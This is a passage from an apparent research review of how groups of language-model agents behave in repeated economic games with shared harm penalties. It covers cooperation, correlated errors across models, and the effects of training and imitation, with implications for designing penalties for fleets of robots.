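where x_i is its own output and S is the total. This is the running example with Shapley shares and a penalty rate of 2. With two agents and b = 15, each produces 5 at the Nash equilibrium, but both would earn more at 3.75. The agents started at 5 and reached 3.75 by the fifth round. Measured as S²/2, the harm fell from 50 to about 28.

The prompts encouraged this. In the bidding game, the prompt explained that lower bids would benefit everyone and advised agents to signal cooperation and punish opponents who exploited them. When a prompt told agents to consider only the current round, they moved to the Nash equilibrium. Cooperation in the Cournot game also faded in the last two rounds, when agents had little left to gain from future cooperation. In contrast, *GovSim*, an earlier study described in *Draining the Energy Commons* (2026), found that most groups of language-model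 agents did not preserve a shared renewable resource.

The payoffs probably explain much of the difference between the results in the Cournot game and the minority game. Agents in the Cournot game all do well if they choose the same low output, while agents in the minority game all lose if they make the same choice. *Do LLMs Beat Nash?* (2026) found a similar divide when copies of the same model played together. The copies did well in games with a common interest, but for several models they scored below the Nash benchmark in games where the two agents had to choose differently.

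A harm penalty can create either situation. Robots that adjust how many shelves they carry per hour can all pick the same level, though they may overshoot before reaching it. But if each robot must either enter a corridor or stay out, they have to make different choices.

Agents' behavior also depends on group size and on what they can see of one another. Yao and colleagues' detailed results come from pairs of agents. They found that larger groups also cooperated when agents could see one another's choices, but behaved erratically when agents saw only the total, even though the total is enough to work out the payoffs. Goodyear and colleagues' agents, by contrast, were steadier when they saw less about the others. An agent needs to see a partner's choices to reward or punish them, but in a routing game the same information may lead agents to switch to the route that was less crowded in the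 last round.

Agents that cooperate under a full shared penalty can also keep the total too low, because their combined payoff counts the harm once for each agent. In the running example with ten agents, v = 1 and λ = 0.1, their combined payoff is highest when the total is 1, while the designer wants 10.

### An explicit shared loss

Huynh, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Cooperation Without Adaptation*, tested a game much closer to a shared harm penalty. Six agents start with 40 units each and can contribute 0, 2 or 4 units in each of ten rounds. If the group contributes less than 120 in total, there is a probability p that all the agents lose what they have kept. This probability acts like a penalty rate. The group does best by contributing nothing when p is below 0.5 and exactly 120 when it is above.

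Four of the five models contributed roughly 20 units per agent at every positive risk, whether p was 0.1 or 1. A different set of four also contributed when p was zero, which could only lower their own payoff. When the prompt stated that only the agent's own payoff mattered, most models contributed much less at zero risk. With that prompt, only GPT-5.6 Luna responded strongly to the size of the risk, contributing 7.7 units at p = 0.1 and 20.1 at p = 0.9. Several models could identify which choice had the higher payoff at a given risk, but this hardly affected what they contributed.

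Agents like these are unlikely to overshoot when the penalty rate goes up, because they barely respond to it. For the same reason, a designer who keeps raising the rate until harm falls could raise it for a long time with little effect.

Copies of the same model can still fail together. In groups of only Qwen3-235B agents, most agents contributed 2 units per round for nine rounds, then almost all of them contributed nothing in the tenth. These groups reached the target in only 2% of games. A single Qwen agent among five Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite agents cut the success rate to 11 games out of 30, because the Gemini agents contributed exactly their share and left no margin for a shortfall.

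*LLM-augmented empirical game theoretic simulation for social-ecological systems* (2025) simulated an economy with an explicit tax on social costs. The tax shifted the Nash equilibrium and kept both farming and fishing going, while removing it left only one kind of activity. This method estimates payoffs by simulation and then looks for an equilibrium, so it can show where agents might settle but not whether they would get there if they all adjusted at once.

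### Mixing models

In *Strategic Algorithmic Monoculture*, Ballestero, Hosseini and colleagues (2026) asked pairs of agents to name, for example, a letter or a city, and rewarded them for giving different answers. On average across 16 models, two copies of the same model still gave the same answer 27% of the time, compared with 4% for two people. The models often reasoned correctly that they should pick something obscure. Pairing different models or raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's text is, made matching answers less common, but people still matched less often.

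Telling a model that its partner was an identical copy changed its written reasoning but had little effect on its answers. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) found that information about similarity can induce cooperation in some games, but less effectively when more than one other agent is involved.

Using different models may also add less diversity than a designer hopes. In *Why Better Models Can Create Riskier Systems*, Ross, So and colleagues (2026) gave seven models the same 64 trading scenarios and removed the part of each response that the gap between price and true value could explain. The remainders were correlated across models, and more strongly among more capable ones. Models from the same company were not significantly more alike than models from different companies. Averaging over any number of such models would still leave a variance of at least 0.010, about half the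 0.021 of a single model.

This correlation wasn't always harmful. In a simulated market, Ross and colleagues found that prices followed the true value more closely as copies of one model replaced traders who acted at random. But when every copy read commentary claiming that the stated value was 25–30% too high, pricing errors were five to seven times as large as with random traders alone. Robots that all rely on the same faulty corridor sensor could fail in the same way.

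The market simulation can't show whether larger groups overshoot more, because its price rule divides the traders' combined orders by the number of traders. This keeps the loop gain from growing with group size.

### Imitation and training

In the repeated games above, the language models adapted only through context, although in Sun and Li's study a formula did part of the updating. Ballestero and colleagues tested single choices with no adaptation. These results are relevant to how existing models respond to a penalty, but they don't show how training under it would change them.

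*Learning Robust Social Strategies with Large Language Models* (2025) trained models by reinforcement learning in two-player social dilemmas, where each player's own interest conflicts with the common one. Standard training made the models more self-interested, although they initially tended to cooperate. A modified algorithm raised their joint payoffs.

People can also change a population of agents by copying whichever ones earn most. In *Evaluating Collective Behaviour of Hundreds of LLM Agents*, Willis, Zhao and colleagues (2026) had language models write 9,216 strategies as computer code, half meant to serve the group and half to serve the individual. Simulated users then imitated more successful users. In larger groups, selfish strategies came to dominate and total payoffs were low.

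Imitation doesn't always have this effect. Huynh and colleagues found that it favoured the model that contributed least when the whole population was a single group of six. In a population of 30 that kept forming new groups of six, it favoured the model that contributed exactly its share, if the risk was moderate or high.

Both the training and the imitation results come from games in which agents can gain at the group's expense. A full or marginal-harm charge at the right rate might prevent the drift towards selfishness, but it would not prevent overshoot. None of these experiments tested robots that all run the same model, and in that case training could even make overshoot more likely, because each update changes every robot at once and the robots can't take turns learning.
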